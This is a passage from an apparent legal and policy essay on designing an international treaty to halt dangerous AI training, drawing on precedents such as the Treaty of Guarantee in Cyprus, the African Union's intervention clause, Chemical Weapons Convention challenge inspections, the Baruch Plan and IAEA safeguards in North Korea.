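A treaty can easily make it unlawful for the host state to refuse a stop, but it is much less clear that a treaty can make it lawful for other states to enter by force and stop the machines. The title of David Wippman's 1995 article, *Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?*, refers to this problem. A government may sign a treaty that allows other states to use force on its territory in certain circumstances, and when those circumstances arise years later, the government then in power may refuse. The legal question is whether the earlier consent or the later refusal prevails.

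The main argument for the later decision starts from Article 53 of the Vienna Convention (not Article 53 of the Charter), which voids a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm when the parties concluded it. A peremptory norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as one that no agreement can set aside. Dajani's *Contractualism in the Law of Treaties* discusses such norms alongside the mandatory rules of private contract law, some of which protect the parties to a deal and others the people outside it. A familiar example is that nobody can sell himself into slavery, even voluntarily. The ban on aggression is a standard example of a peremptory norm. If the ban covers force against a state that objects at the time, a treaty clause permitting such force is void, even if that state signed the treaty earlier.

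Wippman describes the opposing argument in *Military Intervention, Regional Organizations, and Host-State Consent*. In his view, consent is part of the definition of what the ban on intervention forbids, rather than an exception to it, because a prohibited intervention is one against the will of the state. A state that agrees to an operation therefore does not set aside any peremptory norm. Something like this must be right, or else no government could lawfully invite foreign troops to help it. *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent*, by Peters, gives the example of France's 2013 operation in Mali, which followed a request from Mali's interim president.

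This argument does not settle whether the state's will at signature or its will at the moment of action counts. Wippman thinks foreign forces must ordinarily leave if an effective government withdraws its consent, but he finds the case harder if the government had promised not to withdraw it. In 1967, Egypt told the UN to remove the peacekeepers on its territory. Critics replied that Egypt had accepted an obligation to let them finish their mission, and a 1957 memorandum by Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN Secretary-General, recorded such an understanding. U Thant, the Secretary-General in 1967, concluded that the UN was legally required to leave. Wippman suggests reading a requirement of reasonable notice into the right to withdraw consent. For AI, a notice period could keep foreign inspectors in a data centre during a dispute, but it would do little to justify an air strike.

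Wippman also discusses a hypothetical treaty devised by another law professor, Tom Farer. Under it, a group of Caribbean democracies and some NATO members agree that if anyone seizes power unconstitutionally in a member state, the others may intervene to restore the elected government. They may act at the request of the ousted officials or, if nobody can reach those officials, by a two-thirds vote. Farer thinks this would be lawful because the target state consented beforehand. Wippman is more cautious, but he thinks it fair to say that people who have just seized power and don't yet control the country should not be able to revoke the state's earlier consent by themselves.

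Applied to AI, this reasoning gives different answers depending on who refuses:

- If a company refuses and its government wants the system stopped, the government can invite foreign help on the spot. Advance consent isn't needed.
- If rebels or coup leaders hold the data centre, the treaty consent may well survive their objection, as in Farer's example.
- If an effective, recognised government refuses, advance consent is at its weakest. The refusal breaches the treaty, but anyone who wants to use force had better have another legal ground, such as self-defence or Council authorisation.

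The last case most worries supporters of a right to interrupt AI. Article XII of the MIRI draft has to work not only against a rogue company but also against a determined government, where Wippman's exception for usurpers does not help.

Some peace agreements have combined the parties' advance consent with a second legal basis. The 1995 Dayton agreement on Bosnia invited the Security Council to set up a military force that could take enforcement action against violators, and the Council then authorised the force under Chapter VII, so the force did not rest on consent alone. Combining the two is by far the safest arrangement for a drafter, but the Council's authorisation is again subject to the veto.

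A remote shutdown is legally safer than a raid, but it could still be disputed. *Intervention, Prohibition of*, an encyclopedia entry by Kunig, describes the whole ban on intervention as peremptory. On that view, switching off chips against the host's present wishes could face the same objection as attacking them. But the ILC's 2022 list of peremptory norms, which is expressly incomplete, includes aggression and leaves out non-intervention. If the host itself installed the switch under a treaty, and using it breaks nothing, the shutdown would be hard to classify as aggression.

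A force clause could also void the whole treaty. If a treaty is void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, Article 44(5) prevents a court from striking out the offending clause and keeping the rest. If Article XII made the MIRI draft void on this ground, the draft's training limits and inspections would be void too. Stating that the clause permits nothing contrary to the UN Charter would reduce this risk, but the clause would then add little to the rights states already have.

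### Cyprus in 1974

The Treaty of Guarantee of 1960 is the best-known attempt to write advance consent to intervention into a treaty. Cyprus signed it with Greece, Turkey and Britain on becoming independent, and those three states guaranteed its independence and constitution. Article IV required the guarantors to consult one another if someone breached the treaty. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to take action "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. The article didn't specify whether "action" included force. When fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots at the end of 1963, the Cypriot government argued that the treaty could not authorise military intervention without conflicting with the UN Charter.

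On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey asked Britain to intervene jointly, but Britain declined. Turkey landed troops on 20 July, citing Article IV as justification. The coup government collapsed three days later, and Glafcos Clerides, the constitutional stand-in for the president, took over. In mid-August, after peace talks failed, Turkey launched a second offensive that left it in control of more than a third of the island. The Turkish Cypriot leadership declared a separate state there in 1983, and the Security Council called the declaration legally invalid.

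Turkey's case was strongest on the first day. The coup leaders had just seized power, so on Wippman's reasoning they had no right to revoke their country's consent. But Makarios, who had escaped, hadn't invited Turkey either, and a vague word like "action" is a weak basis for an invasion. By August the argument was very poor, because the coup leaders were gone and a lasting partition is the opposite of restoring the 1960 state of affairs.

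The Cypriot treaty limited the purpose of an intervention but left each guarantor to decide when that purpose had been met. An AI treaty that permits intervention could repeat this mistake. A state that seized a data centre to stop a training run might stay to study the weights or keep the chips. The treaty would have to specify which acts it permits and who decides when the operation must end, and make that decision binding on the intervening state.

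### Burundi in 2015–16

The founding treaty of the African Union (AU), adopted in 2000, is clearer. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state decides to. The Assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, so the target state has no veto. Article 4 also bans member states from interfering in one another's internal affairs, and Kunig cites this ban among the treaty statements of the non-intervention principle. The drafters thus gave the power to intervene to the Union instead of individual governments.

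The AU considered using the clause in Burundi after President Pierre Nkurunziza's decision to run for a third term led to protests, a failed coup and killings. On 17 December 2015, the AU's Peace and Security Council authorised a protection mission of up to 5,000 people for six months and gave Burundi 96 hours to accept it. If Burundi refused, the council would recommend that the Assembly use Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and Nkurunziza said it would fight the troops as invaders. At the end of January 2016, the Assembly declined to send the mission without Burundi's consent and sent a delegation to talk to him instead.

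Burundi had consented in advance, in plain words, and the procedure gave it no veto. The Assembly still did not go ahead with the mission. Part of the reason was surely practical, since few governments wanted to send soldiers into a country that had threatened to shoot at them. Heads of state may also have disliked creating a precedent that others could use against them. The mission's legality was open to dispute too, because Article 53 of the Charter seems to require the Security Council's authorisation for a mission like this, but the Union dropped the plan before that question had to be settled.

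A permission to act would be even harder to use against a state with advanced AI. Burundi is one of the poorest countries in the world, whereas a state with a large AI programme is likely to be rich and well armed, or to have a powerful ally. The threat would also be less visible, and states would find it easier to agree about killings in the streets of Bujumbura than about what a half-trained model might do.

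### One treaty or a framework with protocols

Drafters can put the whole scheme into a single treaty or start with a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that under a framework convention, states first agree on general obligations and institutions, then fill in the details through later agreements called protocols. This lets states start before they agree on everything, but they may never get to the difficult parts.

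Environmental law has examples of both outcomes. States adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and, two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which required binding cuts in harmful chemicals. Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026) attributes the protocol's success to solid scientific consensus, visible damage and available substitutes. The climate convention of 1992 set principles without mandatory targets. The American refusal to ratify its Kyoto Protocol weakened that agreement, and the deadlock lasted until the Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced imposed targets with national pledges. A right to interrupt AI resembles the climate case more closely, because experts disagree about the danger, much of the feared damage hasn't happened, and a country that stops a frontier model has no harmless substitute with the same abilities.

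A right of interruption also can't rest on national pledges like those in the Paris Agreement. Such pledges work to some extent for emissions, because a cut by one country helps even if another does nothing. But if each state promises only to stop the AI systems it wants to stop, other states gain no right of interruption.

Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons show how long a protocol can take. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework whose protocols restrict particular weapons, and the UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* reports that human rights groups were still asking states to open negotiations on a protocol at the review conference due to start on 16 November 2026. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* mentions a recent setback for a binding treaty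 on these weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few unwilling military powers can delay all the others.

Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid for AI, in which a broad convention already contains firm obligations and enforcement machinery on issues where states agree. They warn that without these, a framework convention on AI could be as ineffective as many earlier ones. But the hybrid is a poor fit for a right of interruption. States have not agreed to let outsiders stop their AI systems, so that right would probably be left to a later protocol. The governments most likely to need stopping could then join the convention without joining the protocol.

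The core duty to stop therefore belongs in the main treaty, where no party can avoid it. The numerical limits can go in an annex that is faster to amend. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on its list by a special majority vote, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. A FLOP limit needs a similar procedure because it loses its meaning as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and they describe a staged route towards the full agreement. Any permission to use force would be better in a separate protocol. Fewer states would join it, but if a court found it void, the rest of the scheme would remain in force.

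### Legal work before a treaty

Lawyers can act before governments finish a treaty. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology executives call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes Harold Koh's role in an earlier, similar effort, the Oxford Process. This group of international lawyers has published several statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 experts, and plans to address AI as well.

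The many declarations and standards on AI might also become customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty, if states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required. El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* raises this possibility for AI principles in general. A right of interruption has no such practice behind it, since no state is known to have halted another's AI system and claimed a legal right to do so. A statement by experts could still help settle whether a remote shutdown that breaks nothing counts as force, a question on which drafters currently have little guidance, but it could not give anyone the right to switch off a data centre in another country.

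## Setting the trigger and the decision rule

A host state's duty to stop an AI system has no effect until somebody invokes it, so a treaty has to settle who may demand a stop, what evidence they need and how the decision is made. Any rule will lead to some mistakes. Requiring wide agreement makes it more likely that dangerous systems will keep running, while letting one suspicious government act alone makes needless halts more likely.

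### Who may ask, and on what evidence

Weapons treaties usually let only governments make accusations. Under the MIRI draft, any party may raise a concern about another party (Article XI) or request a challenge inspection (Article X), and the coalition's own analysts can also prompt an inspection. An engineer who sees a hidden training run can't start the process, but Scher and colleagues want parties to offer informants asylum and to ban retaliation against them. However, Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body both to protect informants' identities and to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. An informant in an American or Chinese laboratory would have to trust the body to keep their name out of what it sends to their own government, so a drafter should specify which duty prevails.

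The evidence a treaty requires should depend on the action it would justify. An inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a long shutdown can be very expensive. The MIRI draft requires "credible information" before an inspection, "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" before a pause in a declared training run, and "credible evidence" before the use of force. It defines none of these phrases, and the standard for force seems hardly stricter than the one for an inspection. The accuser does not have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence.

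The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, is more precise. A request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information that a state has gathered lawfully, such as satellite images, or both. This works for nuclear tests because instruments in many countries record the ground shaking from an underground explosion. A training run gives off no comparable signal. Much of the evidence would be intelligence about chip purchases, electricity use or staff, which governments are reluctant to reveal. An AI treaty would probably have to accept such evidence and let a technical body examine it in confidence.

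Some proposals leave the trigger to each government. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires states to prepare plans for halting a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a model, and to test those plans regularly. States also report suspected violators to the UN Security Council and promise to negotiate about an enforcement agency, but until that agency exists, each government judges its own companies. The regular tests are worth copying because a government that has never practised a halt may be slow when it needs one.

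### Five ways to decide

Existing treaties and proposals use five rules for deciding on a state's request. The test-ban treaty requires a vote in favour. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. A 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia on searching ships treats silence as consent. The MIRI draft requires consensus for inspections but gives its technical body standing authority over some shutdowns.

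| Rule | Example | Result if nobody acts on the request | What the accused state needs to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Inspections in the MIRI draft | No inspection | Its own vote, if it sits on the Executive Council |
| Approval by vote | Test-ban treaty | No inspection | 22 of 51 council members withholding support |
| Action unless blocked | Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection | 31 of 41 council members voting against |
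| Silence as consent | US–Liberia agreement | Search of the ship | A refusal within two hours |
| Standing authority | Unverifiable chips in the MIRI draft | Shutdown | A veto, if it sits on the Executive Council |

The test-ban treaty gives its council 96 hours to decide on an inspection, which needs at least 30 of the 51 votes. This threshold was a compromise with China, which had wanted a two-thirds majority. The treaty doesn't bar the accused state from voting, but one vote rarely matters on a council of that size. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority votes to end it. For a halt to an AI system, the opposite order makes more sense. A short halt should be easy to start, because delay may be dangerous, but extending it should require a vote, because the losses it causes keep growing.

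The ship-boarding agreement between the United States and Liberia sets a time limit for answering requests. If the US Navy suspects that a Liberian-flagged ship is carrying material for weapons of mass destruction, it asks Liberia for permission to board. If Liberia acknowledges the request but doesn't answer it within two hours, the Navy may board and search the ship. A 2005 protocol to the main convention on unlawful acts at sea has a similar rule with a four-hour limit, but the rule applies only to states that opt in, and they can later opt out.

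A rule like this would help if a small country hosted a foreign company's data centre and its officials were slow to reply, but it wouldn't help if the government refused. Liberia also had little reason to object, since most ships under its flag belong to foreigners and a company in Virginia runs its ship registry. A state that hosts a frontier AI developer has far more at stake. Both maritime texts start the time limit for a reply only when the flag state acknowledges the request. An AI treaty should at least start it when the request arrives.

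### From request to access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical-weapons procedure is the most useful model for an AI treaty, because a large council can't easily stop it and its deadlines run in hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any party may request an inspection of any site in another party's territory. States should first try to clear up doubts by asking questions, which the other side must answer within ten days, but they can skip this stage. The deadlines after a request are mostly in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Annexes have the same binding force as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The procedure runs as follows:

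1. The requesting state writes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It names the accused state, describes the site and sets out which rule it suspects the state of breaking and why.
2. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts preparing a team.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
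4. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the site's location before the team lands.
5. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site. Within 36 hours, it brings the team to the perimeter, where inspectors can watch the exits and take samples.
6. If the two sides disagree about the perimeter, they may negotiate for another 72 hours. The host must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

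Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, three quarters of all 41 Council members. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, the accused has to find those 31 votes among the other 39 members. A state with only a few allies, even powerful ones, has almost no chance of doing this.

But a host that uses every deadline can keep inspectors out for five days after it gets notice. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The host may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment and logging off computers. Chemical inspectors can still test the walls for traces of nerve agent, but AI inspectors would learn very little from logged-off computers. Inspectors also can't search people leaving the site, so an employee could walk out with a model's weights on a drive. The stricter MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours of the Council's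 call and allows searches of people and vehicles leaving the site.

### Why nobody has requested one

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), called challenge inspections the most significant part of the Convention. Yet no state is known to have requested one since the Convention took effect. The threat of an inspection may well deter some states from cheating, which could explain the lack of requests, but it did not deter Syria, which joined in 2013. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government used sarin, a nerve agent, in April 2017.

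Governments also have gentler options, which explain some of their reluctance but are not full substitutes. In 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia was required to answer but not to accept a visit. In Syria, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission. The International Peace Institute (2017), a New York think tank, notes that this mission had no mandate to attribute responsibility, whereas an investigation under Article IX can establish whether a state party used chemical weapons.

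*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (2019)*, an article in an American law journal, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites on 14 April, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. Syria and Russia had little hope of finding the 31 votes needed to block the inspection. If the allies had requested it a day after the attack, the treaty's deadlines would have put inspectors inside a suspected site at about the time the bombs fell.

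The most convincing explanation is that a request is risky for the state that makes it. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. If the accused has removed the evidence, the inspectors find nothing and the accuser looks foolish. A lack of suspicion can't be the reason, because the American government has formally accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the Convention without requesting an inspection of any of them. The 1998 American law implementing the Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention contains no such exception. Scher and colleagues cite the same law as a precedent for putting treaty duties into domestic law.

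These risks would be at least as great for AI, because the evidence would often be secret and hiding a training run takes less work than cleaning up a chemical plant. If each demand for a stop amounts to a public accusation, states could leave their right to demand one unused, even with an excellent voting rule. This is a good reason to let some stops happen without an accusation.

### Letting a technical agency decide

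A technical agency with standing authority can order a stop as part of its ordinary work, so no government has to accuse another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends an arrangement of this kind, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computation threshold and audit models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states parties should ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

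The treaty lets work above the threshold continue as long as the audits go well, whereas the MIRI draft bans large training runs outright. This should make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it also makes it depend heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science. They cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology might not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests that would persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial would be strong evidence, but it could take months.

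The proposal is an outline, and it leaves three problems for a drafter:

- **Disagreement.** It has no voting rule for institutes that reach different conclusions about the same model.
- **Doubt.** Institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptable, but the pause follows only if they determine that it is not. A model about which they remain unsure falls between the two.
- **Independence.** The institutes may have deep access only to models developed in their own countries, so others would have to accept their results. The institute that judges a country's leading developer would then often belong to that country's government.

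The abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the recommendations leave states with final responsibility for enforcing a pause. In practice, a technical finding triggers a duty to stop.

Under Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft, the agency has to judge only whether its methods give sufficient assurance about what the chips are doing. Nobody has to show that a model is dangerous. If the assurance is insufficient, the chips are shut down, and inspectors or approved devices check that they stay off. The host has a reason to cooperate, because it gets its chips back once the agency can verify their use.

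This makes Article VII(3) the better trigger for a quick stop, though "sufficient assurance" is vague. Because verification methods are still immature, the agency could turn off a large share of the world's AI chips or none, depending on how strictly it reads the phrase. The treaty should state what inspectors must be able to detect, such as any training run above a certain size. The rule also covers only facilities the host has declared, not secret ones.

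Another weakness is that each Executive Council member holds a veto over the technical body. If the body found that it couldn't verify an American data centre, the United States could try to veto the finding and leave the machines on. A drafter could prevent this by exempting findings under Article VII(3) from the veto.

### The veto and the Baruch Plan

States argued about vetoes of this kind at the start of nuclear arms control. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Violators would face swift punishment, and Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto because it expected to be outvoted in the UN. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed first banning atomic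 weapons and destroying existing ones. In December the commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council.

Baruch's plan faced obstacles besides the veto, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the new controls were working and the Soviet Union was developing a bomb of its own. Still, Baruch had made the problem harder by adding automatic punishment. The earlier American report behind his plan, by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, relied on warning instead. If a country seized the authority's plants, other governments would notice and have many months to respond before that country could build a bomb. Acheson thought a clause about punishment added little, because punishing a great power meant war whatever the voting rule.

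The MIRI draft includes a veto, which Gromyko also favoured. Suppose American intelligence finds what looks like an undeclared cluster in China. The United States asks for an explanation, and China replies that the building is a weather-forecasting centre. If the United States then requests an inspection, China can block it by voting no in the Executive Council. China can also block a formal finding that it has broken the treaty, because that too requires consensus. The United States could do the same if the suspicious building were in Texas. Other parties may complain, but they have no vote unless the two founders admit them to the Council.

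The veto makes refusing an inspection a treaty right, when it would otherwise be a breach to which other states could lawfully respond. This legal difference remains even though defenders of the veto can correctly reply, as Acheson might have, that in practice nobody can force inspectors into a nuclear-armed country anyway, and that the Americans would take a refusal as a sign of guilt and could act on it.

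The draft also applies the veto inconsistently. Each declared run that needs approval must have written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can block it. Either country can also block the inspection of an undeclared run by objecting. Yet Article XII lets a single party use force against a suspected violator and face the Council's review afterwards, so a government could bomb a building that it would need the accused's agreement to inspect.

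Rival states can agree to stronger inspection rights than this. The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases and related facilities, without asking a joint council for approval. None took place after March 2020, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia refused, but both governments had accepted the principle. The MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 per year in each party's territory. If a party could use some of those 20 without approval, the cap would limit harassment without letting the accused block every visit.

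The chemical-weapons rule excludes both parties to a dispute from the decision. Adopting it would require a bigger Council, because a dispute between the United States and China would otherwise leave nobody to decide.

### A hidden run against the clock

Acheson and Lilienthal could rely on warning because building a bomb takes a long time. A training run can be much quicker. Since 16 H100s need about two years (730 days) to reach the draft's training limit, a single chip would need 16 × 730 = 11,680 days, and a cluster of N chips needs about 11,680/N days. (Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, so the largest would take somewhat longer.)

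| H100s in the hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues' view of how hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |

The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and 5 days to clarify it. If the Council then calls an inspection, the host has 24 hours to grant access. If the five days run from the first notice, the process takes six days plus the Council's deliberations, for which the draft sets no deadline. Assuming somebody noticed the run as it began and the Council agreed at once, a cluster of 1,000 chips would be about halfway to the limit when inspectors arrived. A cluster of 10,000 would reach the limit eight hours before the accused state had to acknowledge the concern.

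A party can save time by going straight to the Council for an inspection. If 10,000 chips were running, the United States and China would then have about four hours to agree. The older treaties would be no faster, since a chemical-weapons host can take five days to admit inspectors and test-ban inspectors may take six days to arrive. Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before using force. That is plausible for smaller clusters, but those are also the hardest to find.

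This arithmetic somewhat overstates the problem. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below it with current methods to be safe, and a model slightly above it need not be dangerous. If the danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would need 117 days to reach it, long enough for any of these procedures. A cluster of that size also takes months to build, and under the draft any undeclared cluster above 16 H100s is already a violation. The trigger should therefore be the discovery of an undeclared site, whether or not anyone can show that training has begun.

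The treaty could also require a provisional stop. When a party requested an inspection, the host would have to idle the site until inspectors had seen it, unless a council without the two disputants voted to cancel the request. A longer halt would need a vote in favour. The provisional stop would protect against a fast run if the host obeyed, but rivals could abuse it. If all 20 permitted inspections targeted the same data centre and each halted it for three days, it would lose 60 days a year, about a sixth of its working time. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Council consider charging an abusive accuser for some of an inspection's cost, and the test-ban treaty also lets its council suspend the accuser's right to make requests. An AI treaty with provisional stops would need both penalties and a limit on repeated requests against the same site.

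## Inspecting the site and confirming the stop

Inspectors may enter a data centre to check whether forbidden work is under way, or to confirm that a site under a halt order is still off. Catching a forbidden training run requires them to learn something about what the chips are computing, which the host will usually regard as secret, while confirming a halt only requires them to establish that the chips are computing nothing. Nuclear inspectors have long done both kinds of work. In North Korea they tried both at the same site, and were much better at confirming a halt than at uncovering what had happened before it.

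### What nuclear inspectors may do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and records, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who works with items under safeguards. This access applies only to projects that the agency supports and activities that states have asked it to check.

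Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and decides such questions by simple majority, without vetoes. It calls on the state to correct the breach and informs the UN Security Council. If the state still does nothing, the Board can suspend the agency's assistance and ask for its materials and equipment back. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights. Under rules from the 1960s, the agency may ask a state to stop building or running a nuclear plant only if the Board explicitly decides that it should, and the agency can't carry out the stop itself.

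The International Atomic Energy Agency's agreements with individual states set out its inspectors' detailed powers. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) contains the model texts. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sign a standard agreement dating from the early 1970s. The state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. On routine visits, they may enter only agreed points in a plant and spend no more than 50 inspector-days a year on each reactor.

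If this isn't enough, the agency can request a special inspection, which may cover other places and records. The state must consult at once, but the extra access needs its agreement. A dispute over access can go to arbitration, but the Board doesn't have to wait for the result. It may decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to allow it without delay.

The Board may also report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The Board doesn't need proof of a diversion, and the state can't challenge the finding in arbitration. Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft relies on the same idea, since a lack of assurance is enough to trigger a shutdown. The IAEA's finding can lead to a report and the penalties in Article XII of the Statute, but it doesn't trigger a shutdown.

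The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The IAEA developed it after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear sites. Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They may also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country, though a state that can't provide access need only make "every reasonable effort" to help in another way. The protocol also lets inspectors visit closed facilities to confirm that they remain out of use. A treaty on halting AI would need a similar clause for data centres.

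Under both the standard nuclear agreement and the older rules, inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff. If drafters want AI inspectors to be able to order machines shut down, they will have to write that power into the treaty.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992). At Yongbyon, about 90 kilometres north of Pyongyang, it had a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It declared that it had extracted only one batch of plutonium, weighing less than 100 grams, while a bomb takes several kilograms.

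Inspectors began visiting in mid-1992 and at first received a lot of cooperation. But the plutonium they were shown did not match the waste from the extraction process, which suggested undeclared plutonium, according to an IAEA fact sheet. Because radioactive elements decay at known rates, the samples also indicated when the plutonium had been extracted, which appeared to be in several batches over a period of years.

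The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On 9 February 1993 the Director General formally requested a special inspection, relying partly on American satellite photographs. The IAEA reported later that year that North Korea had offered to keep discussing the discrepancies but still would not open the sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the request. In that time, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's training limit four times. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service.

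North Korea still didn't admit the inspectors to the two sites, and by the IAEA's account it allowed no inspection activity for months from September 1993. The best remaining evidence was in the reactor. If inspectors had measured selected fuel rods and recorded their positions, they could have estimated how long the fuel had been there, and so judged whether North Korea had removed an earlier load and extracted its plutonium. In May 1994, workers hurriedly pulled out some 8,000 rods and dumped them in baskets. NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)* describes this as deliberate and says it made the tests impossible.

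The inspectors had therefore shown that the declaration was probably false, but they could not establish how much plutonium was missing. For that they needed the cooperation of the host state, which had strong reasons to refuse.

### Eight years under seal

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactor at Yongbyon, the plutonium plant and related facilities, including two larger reactors under construction. In return, an American-led consortium would build two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze, and the agency kept inspectors in the country continuously. They put seals on the equipment and on the pond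 that held the 8,000 rods, and used 15 cameras to monitor the frozen facilities around the clock.

The freeze held for eight years. The small reactor could make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and it made none. The rods, which contained enough for several more bombs, stayed in the pond. The larger reactors, which would have produced far more, remained unfinished. Throughout the freeze, the IAEA was unable to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration, as it reported in December 2002. The Agreed Framework had let North Korea put off full compliance until the new reactor project was well advanced. The freeze is an encouraging precedent for AI because it means rivals can confirm a halt while still disagreeing about what happened before it.

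But inspectors at Yongbyon couldn't see what North Korea was doing elsewhere. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korea denied having admitted it. The consortium suspended fuel oil deliveries in November. It was also years behind with the reactors, having poured the first concrete only that August. By the end of 2002, each side could point to a commitment that the other had not met.

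On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. According to the IAEA, North Korean officials broke the seals later that month, covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, but inspectors saved the recordings. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002) reports that by 26 December workers had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor and two inspectors were still in the country. The inspectors left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993. It later said that it had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods, and it tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

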